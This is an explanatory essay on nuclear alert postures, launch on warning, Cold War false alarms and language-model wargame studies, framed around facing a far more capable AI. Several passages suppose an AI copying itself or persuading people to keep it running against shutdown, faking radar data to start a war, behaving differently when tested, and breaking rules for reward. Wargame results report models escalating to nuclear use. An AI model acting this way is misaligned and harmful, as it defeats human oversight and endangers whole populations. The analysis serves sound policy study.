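# Military alert and restraint in the face of a far more capable AI

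## What are alert postures, and what changes when one side is a far more capable AI?

An alert posture covers how ready a military's forces are to fight at short notice and who may order them to act. In a crisis, a nuclear-armed state can raise its alert posture by moving bombers away from their bases, sending submarines to sea, and sometimes authorizing officers in advance to act without waiting for orders. Restraint is choosing not to raise alerts, strike or escalate when one could. Most of what strategists know about alerts and restraint comes from rivalries between human governments, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, which could count each other's missiles and make informed guesses about each other's thinking.

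A superior system would disrupt both habits. The term means an AI, or a group of AIs working together, so capable that no military can match it or verify its reasoning. No military has yet faced one, so arguments about how commanders would behave rely on Cold War history, exercises, models and deterrence theory. Their vocabulary comes from the same sources.

### Day-to-day and raised alert

The Pentagon devised the best-known alert scale, the American Defense Condition system (DEFCON), in 1959 to raise alert levels in a coordinated way (Burr and Kimball, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, 2022). Leaders in Washington already ordered alerts almost routinely, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a study of declassified records.

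DEFCON numbers fall as readiness rises. The Federation of American Scientists' page *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes DEFCON 5 as normal peacetime readiness. DEFCON 4 adds intelligence work and tighter security, DEFCON 3 raises forces above normal readiness, DEFCON 2 raises them further, and DEFCON 1 is maximum readiness. Commands can be at different levels at the same time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the nuclear bomber and missile command went to DEFCON 2 while most of the military was at DEFCON 3.

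Raising the alert level involves physical changes to the force. Acton (2013) writes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that states ordinarily keep much of their nuclear force off alert. They can bring it up within hours or days by dispersing bombers, mobile missiles and submarines, or by fitting warheads to missiles normally kept without them. A dispersed force is harder to destroy, but an opponent may read the dispersal as preparation for an attack, and dispersal can make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

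Day-to-day readiness differs widely between countries. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 4,012 warheads on missiles and aircraft in January 2026, out of about 9,745 in their military stockpiles. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China stores the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads away from their launchers. An American missile on an ordinary day may therefore be closer to launch than a Chinese one some way into a crisis, so an observer can learn little from a change in alert level without knowing where the force started.

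### Weapons that must always work and never go off

The case for keeping missiles ready to launch is that an attack would leave little time to respond. A land-based missile travels between Russia and the United States in under thirty minutes. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis subtract from this the minutes that crews need to identify the attack, brief the president and carry out a launch. Using figures from the early 2010s, they estimate that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide.

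Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. The National Security Archive (2019) published records of the American debate over it. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought in 1970 that the option would make a Soviet strike on American missile fields unattractive, since the missiles might be gone before the warheads arrived. William Odom, a White House aide, objected in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough to confirm an attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. That November, NORAD, the continental warning command, had a false alarm. The Reagan administration kept its policy deliberately vague, refusing to rely irrevocably on launch on warning but also refusing to let Moscow rule it out.

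Time pressure can lead a president to respond to a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2019). Waiting for better evidence lowers the first risk but raises the second.

Another fear is that an enemy will kill the president or cut the telephone lines. Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to use weapons if leaders are cut off. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, subordinates were most likely to use them after a nuclear first strike had made it impossible for the president and defence officials to communicate.

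Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authority. Steps towards one goal tend to weaken the other, a conflict analysts call the always/never dilemma. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) sorts states by when their leaders hand over the ability to fire. Under delegative control, officers have it in peacetime. Under conditional control, which Arceneaux attributes to Russia and North Korea, leaders hand it over early in a crisis, just when uncertainty is spreading and an opponent is watching for hostile signs. Under assertive control, as in China, leaders keep it until late in a crisis. Assertive control is the calmest arrangement in a crisis, but a state that adopts it accepts that a first strike might leave it unable to retaliate.

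De-alerting aims to improve safety by making weapons slower to launch. Proposals include pinning open the safety switches in missile silos, piling metres of soil on top of the silos, and storing warheads elsewhere. The Obama administration considered lowering alert rates in 2010 but decided against it, reasoning that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert. Brown and Lewis instead propose changing the president's orders so that the military plans to retaliate over days and nobody has to decide in minutes.

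All of this assumes that an enemy has not corrupted the warning data or communications. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an adversary's AI could pose new threats to command and control. If a far more capable AI could forge convincing radar data, it could start a war by tricking a state that launches on warning into firing its missiles.

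### Deterrence, reassurance and stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that attacking is worse than holding back. According to Schaub (2009), a threat works if defying it has a lower expected value for the opponent than complying. Suppose a potential invader values a province at 10, has an 80 per cent chance of taking it, and would suffer losses of 3 in the war. Attacking then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 and staying at home is worth 0, so the invader attacks.

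Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's expected gain. A defender who mines the beaches, cutting the odds of a successful attack to 20 per cent, brings the value of attacking down to 2 − 3 = −1. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) stresses that the power to deny works before a war as well as during it. The attacker can see the defences and account for them when deciding whether to attack. Deterrence by punishment raises the attacker's expected cost without changing the odds of success. A defender who credibly threatens the invader's cities, raising that cost from 3 to 9, also brings the value of attacking down to −1.

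Reassurance raises the value of not attacking by making an attack unnecessary. A state reassures a nervous neighbour when it pulls its missiles back from the border and lets inspectors confirm the move. If the invader in the example expects to be attacked next year anyway, staying at home may be worth −4 to it, and both threats just described will fail. This seems to be a common way for deterrence to go wrong. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, studied 39 American attempts since 1945 to protect other countries, four cases in depth, and concluded that desperation over security or status drives aggression more often than opportunism does. They studied large conventional attacks, so their finding is stronger evidence about motives than about nuclear crises.

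Deterrence by punishment requires weapons that survive the enemy's first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate devastatingly after an attack. For example, a missile submarine hidden in the Atlantic can still fire after every base at home has been destroyed. Surviving weapons are not enough, because, as Arceneaux notes, a weak command system undermines the capability. If the enemy knows that the order to fire won't reach a submarine, that submarine doesn't deter it.

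Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Two countries have it if they keep all their missiles in hidden submarines, but not if they keep them on open launch pads, where whoever fires first destroys the other's force. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that fear of a surprise attack could itself push a government to attack. Acton's stricter definition covers only first use out of that fear, and it includes incentives that leaders merely perceive. Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy because they could quantify them. Acton lists emotion, miscommunication and bad advice among the factors they left out, and bad advice becomes a larger worry when the adviser is cleverer than anyone who might catch it. Schelling and the US government also wanted to coerce opponents, a goal that *Strategic Stability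 and Its Limits* describes as often at odds with stability.

A "human in the loop" rule allows a weapon to be used only if a person authorises it. For example, when a radar picks out an aircraft, the missile isn't fired until an officer approves the shot. A person "on the loop" can only interrupt a machine that otherwise proceeds alone, and a fully automated weapon has no such person. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes these distinctions and records broad national pledges of human control over nuclear use, but no agreed definition of what they require. An officer who approves whatever the screen recommends still satisfies the "in the loop" rule, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, can make the rule ineffective even when everyone follows it.

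### Adviser, instrument or independent power

A superior system could enter this world in three roles, and the tools above fit them unequally well.

| | Adviser to a military | Instrument of a rival state | Power acting for itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the weapons | The military that takes the advice | The rival's forces, perhaps with the system directing them | The system, so far as it can seize, build or direct them |
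| Whose aims it serves | Supposedly the military's own | The rival government's | Its own |
| What one can threaten | Foreign enemies, as before; the system itself only with neglect or shutdown | The rival's cities, forces, leaders and data centres | Computers and power supplies, if it still depends on ones within reach |

Rendall and colleagues worry that decision-makers who overlook an AI adviser's limitations will rely too heavily on its judgement in a crisis. Their examples are systems short of superintelligence, which may miss things people grasp intuitively or be manipulated by an adversary. A superior system might have neither fault, yet its users might be just as unable to tell good advice from bad.

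Like other opponents, a rival state with such a system has a population and a government that wants to survive, so it can be threatened with punishment. It is uncertain whether those threats could still be carried out.

An AI acting for itself has no cities to threaten, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. They also see Schelling's trap in this relationship, because humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates a shutdown, and both may have reason to move first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

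A government that sees its rival suddenly act with unusual skill may not know whether the rival's leaders are still giving the orders or an AI is. If an AI is, threatening those leaders may accomplish nothing.

### Unbeatable, unverifiable, uncatchable

"Cannot be checked or matched" bundles together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

A far more capable AI might have forces that cannot be beaten. This alone changes less than it seems to, because a small nuclear power that would lose any war with a large one can still deter it if a few of its warheads would survive an attack. A system that could disarm its opponent would be more alarming. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon is doubtful, and thinks countermeasures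 could defeat such schemes even against a superintelligence. Nobody can test either view yet, but even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could make a state quick to launch its weapons.

Another claim is that the AI's reasoning cannot be verified. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so good conduct in trials is weak evidence of its goals. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes this evidence even weaker. A general can question a staff officer about a plan and consult another officer of equal skill. When a far more capable AI produces the plan, the explanation also comes from the AI, and no human expert is skilled enough to audit it.

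The remaining claim is that rivals cannot catch up with its progress. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, the better AI improves it faster, and the leader pulls away. Sceptics reply that ideas must still pass through procurement and factories, and that spies could make any lead short-lived. Whether rivals can catch up matters for war and peace because of the commitment problem. A bargain fails when a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it, so a state that expects to be helpless in two years has little reason to accept even a generous treaty today.

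When the AI is an adviser, the main problem is that no one can verify its reasoning, even if its military is otherwise weak. An AI used by a rival is dangerous mainly because of its forces and its lead. An AI acting for itself could pose all three problems.

### AI in late 2026

No existing AI is a superior system in the military sense. Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, call superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility". They also describe coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing process, and cite systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. Reasoning that people can't verify is already a problem in a milder form, while unbeatable forces remain hypothetical. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect general human-level AI within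 a decade.

AI appears to play a modest part in nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda report that it contributes to many of them. The working assumption is that it mostly handles maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for targeting, launch authority or advising leaders in a crisis. Secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming that assumption.

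## What does raising the alert achieve against an opponent that outclasses every defence?

A government raises its alert level to make its forces harder to destroy and to show an opponent that it is ready to fight. A far more capable AI might overcome that protection and ignore the signal, but the alert would still carry its usual risks of accident and provocation. Cold War alerts and false alarms are the best evidence of how large those risks are and what kept them from leading to war.

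### How a precaution becomes a threat

In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, where they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft to other airfields. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual stations. Bracken points out in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that in a crisis the same dispersal might have looked like preparation for a bomber attack.

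It did little harm in 1978 because each side could see that the rest of the other's forces were quiet. On a high alert, all the forces move at once. When one side takes a precaution, the other detects what looks like a threat and takes a precaution of its own, which the first side then sees as a threat. Bracken describes the two arsenals as tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to the rest. He compares them with the European armies of 1914, whose mobilisations set one another off even though every army was following its plan.

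More activity also produces more coincidences. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received four reports that made each other more believable: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were a small escort for Syria's president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

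Leaders also have imperfect control over the alerts they order, a problem that *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (Sagan 1985) brought to wide attention. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, examines the secret alert that President Nixon ordered in October 1969 to make Moscow press North Vietnam for concessions. Commanders resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored others, and carried out a few more vigorously than asked. Moscow did not help with Vietnam, and Burr and Kimball suggest that it may have found the alert pointless because the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a crisis.

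### The alerts of 1962, 1973 and 1983

During the Cuban missile crisis both sides raised their nuclear alert levels, the Americans further than the Soviets. In Burr and Kimball's account, fear of accidents and miscalculation pushed both leaders towards a settlement, so the alert may have helped by frightening them. But it also made ordinary mishaps more dangerous. On 24 October a Soviet spacecraft exploded in orbit, and the astronomer Bernard Lovell later wrote that the United States mistook the explosion for a massive missile attack. His account is hard to check because, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the warning centre's logs for those days are still classified.

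In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote in a letter that Moscow might act alone in the Middle East. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials responded by ordering a DEFCON 3 alert without the president, and Soviet intelligence reported it very quickly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* is an account of the Politburo meeting that followed, by a Foreign Ministry official who attended. The head of the KGB wanted to answer "mobilization with mobilization", and the defence minister wanted to call up at least 50,000 men. Brezhnev then asked what would happen if they did not respond, and most of the others welcomed the idea. The Soviet general staff had made no plans to intervene, and Burr and Kimball call the original letter a bluff. The alert therefore probably deterred very little, and the episode ended because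 the Soviet government chose not to mobilize in return.

Brezhnev could do that because he believed Nixon had become too nervous and needed to cool down. Commanders facing a superior system would have no such explanation of its behaviour to rely on.

In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet and allied forces responded with 36 intelligence flights, and the Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, American and British intelligence had seen such activity only in past crises. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations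 with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the Western alert in reply, and the exercise finished on schedule.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Maloney (2015) finds no evidence that Soviet forces reached a posture for a massive strike, but cites a Soviet general, Matvei Burlakov, who said in 2005 that the plan had been to strike first with nuclear weapons once tension began to rise. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that Moscow had neither the means nor a plan for a first strike on America's strategic forces. Burlakov and Podvig may be referring to different weapons, since Burlakov commanded troops in Europe. If Burlakov was right, a Western counter-alert could have triggered a Soviet nuclear strike.

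### What stopped the false alarms

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four occasions since the late 1970s when warning systems reported attacks that were not happening. It says the American and Russian forces each came close to launching twice.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Tension was low that month, so officers were sceptical from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how the radar sites then told the warning centre they could see no missiles. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning President Carter about 2,200 incoming missiles when an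 aide rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this call to the same night, but Daryl Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

In June 1980 a faulty chip began putting 2s where a routine message should have had zeros, so command centres saw 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. In less than two minutes the bomber command ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and an airborne command post later took off in the Pacific. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to Carter, explains that the alarm went no further because the duty officers' boards also showed the direct signals from radars and satellites, which were blank. Engineers installed a fix after 3 June, but it failed to catch the same fault on 6 June.

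On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then several. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, looked at the satellite's picture, saw no launch and reported a false alarm. He also reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than a few missiles and that the system was new and unproven. Investigators later blamed software that had misread difficult lighting conditions. Podvig thinks senior officers would probably have reached the same conclusion without Petrov. If they had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

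The last of the four came in January 1995, when a Russian radar picked up a research rocket from Norway that was much larger than earlier ones from the same site. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had apparently not received the notice. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, though Podvig doubts that he did. No account of the incident describes Russian leaders issuing even the preliminary command.

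Three of these alarms ended when someone checked evidence that the fault had not affected. All four came when the people on duty had reason to doubt that war was starting. Podvig adds a less reassuring safeguard, which is that Soviet operators knew their equipment was poor. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

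It is hard to say how reassuring this record is, because each escape can count as proof that the safeguards work or as proof that disaster was near. Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute also uses. A superior AI that could alter the radar returns and the satellite picture as well as the display would remove the check that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

### When is an alert worth its cost?

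A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss an alert would prevent, and C the expected cost of the alert itself, such as accidents and worn-out crews. Without an alert the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − e)L + C. The alert lowers the total only if peL is greater than C, that is, if

p > C/(eL).

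Take L = 100 and C = 6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Share of the loss an alert prevents (e) | Attack probability needed to justify it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 1.20, which is impossible |

A one-in-ten chance of attack would justify raising the alert against an ordinary opponent, but the government would need to think an attack more likely than not if the opponent could defeat most of what an alert protects. When an alert saves only a twentieth of the loss, even a government certain of attack should not raise it, because it would lose 6 to save 5.

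So far the rule assumes that an alert doesn't change the chance of attack, but the Cold War cases suggest that it does. Suppose the alert frightens the opponent and makes an attack 5 percentage points more likely. The threshold at e = 0.6 rises only from 0.10 to about 0.13, but at e = 0.1 it rises from 0.60 to 1.05, which no probability can reach. If the alert instead deters the opponent and makes an attack 5 percentage points less likely, the threshold at e = 0.1 drops from 0.60 to 0.15.

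An alert that protects almost nothing can still make sense if the opponent heeds it as a warning. A rival government with a superior AI might do so, though the alerts of 1969 and 1973 are weak evidence that such warnings work. Nobody knows how an AI acting on its own behalf would interpret one.

### What a single alarm proves

The rule also needs a value for p, which after an alarm is lower than the warning system's accuracy suggests. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, that the sensors detect 95 per cent of real attacks, and that they give a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet nights. Over a million such nights, the sensors would detect 95 of 100 attacks and give 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 95 in 10,094, or about 0.9 per cent, which is far below the lowest threshold in the table.

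If a second sensor with the same accuracy and entirely separate faults also sounds the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 47 per cent. A third such sensor raises it to nearly 99 per cent. In a crisis, if officers already think the chance of attack is 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 49 per cent. NORAD's procedure reportedly gave strategic intelligence the same weight as a radar or a satellite, so high tension and one faulty sensor could together have passed for a confirmed attack.

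Matching alarms from several sensors are stronger evidence than a single alarm only if the sensors fail independently. An opponent that controls several of them can make them agree, and three matching alarms are then no better evidence than one. If it can both fake an attack and hide a real one whenever it likes, the displays give commanders no reason to change their estimate of whether an attack is under way.

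AI could make warnings more reliable in the ordinary case. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and suggests that AI could also spot a failing sensor. In the example above, cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.9 to almost 9 per cent. But if one AI filters every sensor, a single fault in it could affect all their readings at once. Its operators would also lose the habit of doubt that protected their Soviet predecessors, because they would get little practice in disbelieving a system that is nearly always right. For now this is a minor issue in the United States, where nuclear operations are a lower priority for AI than other military uses, according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability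 in the Age of AI*.

### Dispersal, rapid launch and cutting the wires

Alert measures differ most in what happens when the warning behind them is false.

| Measure | Protects against | Result if the sensors show a false attack | Can leaders undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersal | Strikes on known bases | Forces scatter and alarm the other side | Yes, in hours or days |
| Launch on warning | Loss of missiles in their silos | Nuclear war by mistake | No |
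| Predelegation | Death or isolation of leaders | An officer may fire without orders | Only until someone fires |
| Isolating networks | Computer intrusion | Centres cannot compare what they see | Yes |
| Manual communications | Forged or altered electronic orders | Orders arrive late | Yes |

**Dispersal** is worthwhile if even a small part of the force survives. Soviet planners expected to keep only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers in an American attack, and Podvig cites their estimate that these could still destroy 80 targets. A superior system might find more of the launchers, but it is uncertain whether it could find them all, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even the winner of an AI race would gain complete domination. The risk of accidents is better documented. The United States kept armed bombers in the air from 1961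 and stopped in 1968 after accidents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), while Soviet bombers never flew armed patrols. Dispersal can be reversed, but an opponent that can fake warnings could make a state disperse repeatedly, tiring its crews and learning where they go.

Launch on warning saves missiles only if sensors detect the attack in time. A superior AI might begin with sabotage or computer intrusion, which produce no rocket plume for a satellite to detect. Even against ordinary threats, the procedure leaves little time to think. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that a president may get a briefing as short as thirty seconds and then six minutes or less to decide, and that 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. Officers would have to discover any false data in those same few minutes.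 Russia has moved towards this option in its published doctrine. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" of a missile launch, and a 2024 revision adds massive air attacks. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep attackers guessing.

**Predelegation** makes it less useful to kill the leadership, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war on their own reading of events. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which Washington withdrew at the end of the Cold War. In 1962 some American interceptor pilots carried nuclear missiles that they could have fired at their own discretion. A far more capable AI might cut communications and let an officer conclude that the capital had been destroyed. Blair also warns that intruders might produce false presidential orders with valid codes, which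 would make even a centralised system obey someone other than the president.

**Isolating networks** closes routes to an intruder who is not already inside. But a site cut off by isolation can look the same as one cut off by an attack. In 1961 the American bomber command lost contact with its warning sites all at once, and learned that there had been no attack only when a bomber near the radar base at Thule in Greenland radioed in. Cimbala (2018), in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, warns that cyberattacks could cut communications between governments in a crisis and make it harder for each side to assess the other. A state that isolates its networks too thoroughly does some of the same damage to its own forces.

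**Falling back on manual communications** gives commanders a channel that a corrupted computer cannot rewrite. After the 1980 alarms, the Pentagon opened permanent voice circuits between its warning centres so that officers could identify false displays quickly. Voice alone is weaker protection today because AI can imitate a known speaker. Couriers, paper codes and meetings in person are more trustworthy, but they take hours. Submarines can tolerate that delay because they can wait months for orders, but silo missiles may have only minutes. A raised alert can also remove a manual check. Blair writes that an American submarine would surface to confirm an unexpected launch order, but would skip this step if an alert had come first.

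On this comparison, leaders facing a superior system should prefer measures that they can reverse and that don't rely on what a screen shows them. Commanders should move some forces quietly, open independent communication channels and hold fire.

### Would holding back give up the power to retaliate?

A supporter of launch on warning can accept all the arithmetic and still object that it only covers what happens once a crisis has begun. An opponent has more reason to attack a state if it knows the state will hold back even as its missiles are destroyed and its leaders killed. Launch on warning or predelegation may be the only way to keep retaliation possible, and on that view a state causes the crisis by being expected to show restraint in it.

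Against an ordinary opponent this is a serious argument. For it to hold, the policy must reduce the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of accidental war. According to Bracken, NORAD and other commands handled about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982, or 375 a year. If one in 100,000 of them led to a launch (an invented figure), the policy would add roughly a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. A government in real danger of a disarming strike might accept that risk.

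Whether a far more capable AI would be used to fake an attack depends on whether it serves a rival state or acts for itself. A rival state has little reason to fake an attack from its own territory, since the retaliation would hit it. It would do better to blind the sensors, so that no warning triggers a launch. It might also make the attack appear to come from a third country. An AI acting for itself could gain more from faking an attack, because two human governments would destroy each other's forces while it stood aside. It could cause a false alarm deliberately instead of waiting for a chip to fail, so the historical rate of false alarms is a poor guide to how often it would succeed.

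Launch on warning helps only if the opponent can find and destroy the state's weapons but cannot tamper with its warning system. This is possible, since tracking submarines and corrupting radar data are different skills. But the state would have to know it was in this position, and it would be relying on its own engineers to rule out an intruder more capable than they are.

Predelegation is easier to defend if its conditions are narrow. The Soviet system known as Perimeter could send launch orders straight to the silos by rocket if the normal chain of command had failed. Leaders first had to issue a preliminary command. A reserve command post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that the leadership and the central command post were gone. Soviet officials discussed making the last step automatic, but Podvig finds that they never did, so someone still had to judge the situation.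 Heat, blast and radiation at many separate sites are much harder to fake than dots on a display. This arrangement allows retaliation after the leaders are dead without requiring anyone to decide in six minutes.

The officers in the bunker would know that their country had been hit but might not know by whom, and a superior system could exploit that uncertainty. The arrangement also deters only opponents that know about it, and Moscow never explained its procedures to Washington.

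The objection therefore rules out simply doing nothing, but it does not justify launch on warning. A state can reasonably hold back in a crisis if it has already put weapons where they may survive and given a few officers tightly limited orders. A state that relies on missiles in known silos has no good choice once it receives warning of an attack, which is one reason Blair wants the United States to get rid of its silo-based missiles.

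## What have AI systems advised in simulated and real crises?

In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had to decide whether the warnings on their displays were real. Militaries now also use AI that interprets evidence and suggests how to respond. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Most of the evidence about AI advice in crises concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

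These models are the closest thing to a superior system that researchers have been able to test, though none of them is one. In simulations they often threaten nuclear war and sometimes start one, at rates that vary enormously with the game's rules and the question's wording. In a real incident in spring 2026, a chatbot reportedly got a fact wrong, and American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because people believed the error.

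### The first wargames with language models

Long before language models existed, American efforts to replace human wargame players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use, according to *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The usual explanation is that the programs lacked moral values and empathy.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would escalate. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On every turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a world with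 no conflict.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began peacefully. Countries tended to arm against one another, and in rare cases one of them launched nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

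Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and asked each team to advise the president. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned for Beijing's response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times in each configuration, with one model writing a whole team's discussion.

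The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. The more advanced models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, matched the experts on fewer actions, 10 and 9 respectively. The simulated teams chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The models responded oddly to instructions. When the researchers added the president's priorities of protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the simulated teams did. Their discussions still had what the researchers call "a farcical harmony", so a commander who wanted to hear a staff argue would have learned little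 from them.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more dangerous game played by three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

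On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The actions formed a 30-rung escalation ladder, an idea borrowed from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored the rungs from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw verbal descriptions of the rungs but not the scores. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three rungs higher, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

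In every game, at least one side signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical use, which starts with a nuclear strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes on cities. The models differed most at the highest levels of escalation. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

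| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars began when the accident rule moved a lower choice to the top of the ladder. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

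GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six appearances and never won. In games with one, it reached that level in all eight and won six. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, just after Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation. A military that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a time limit would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

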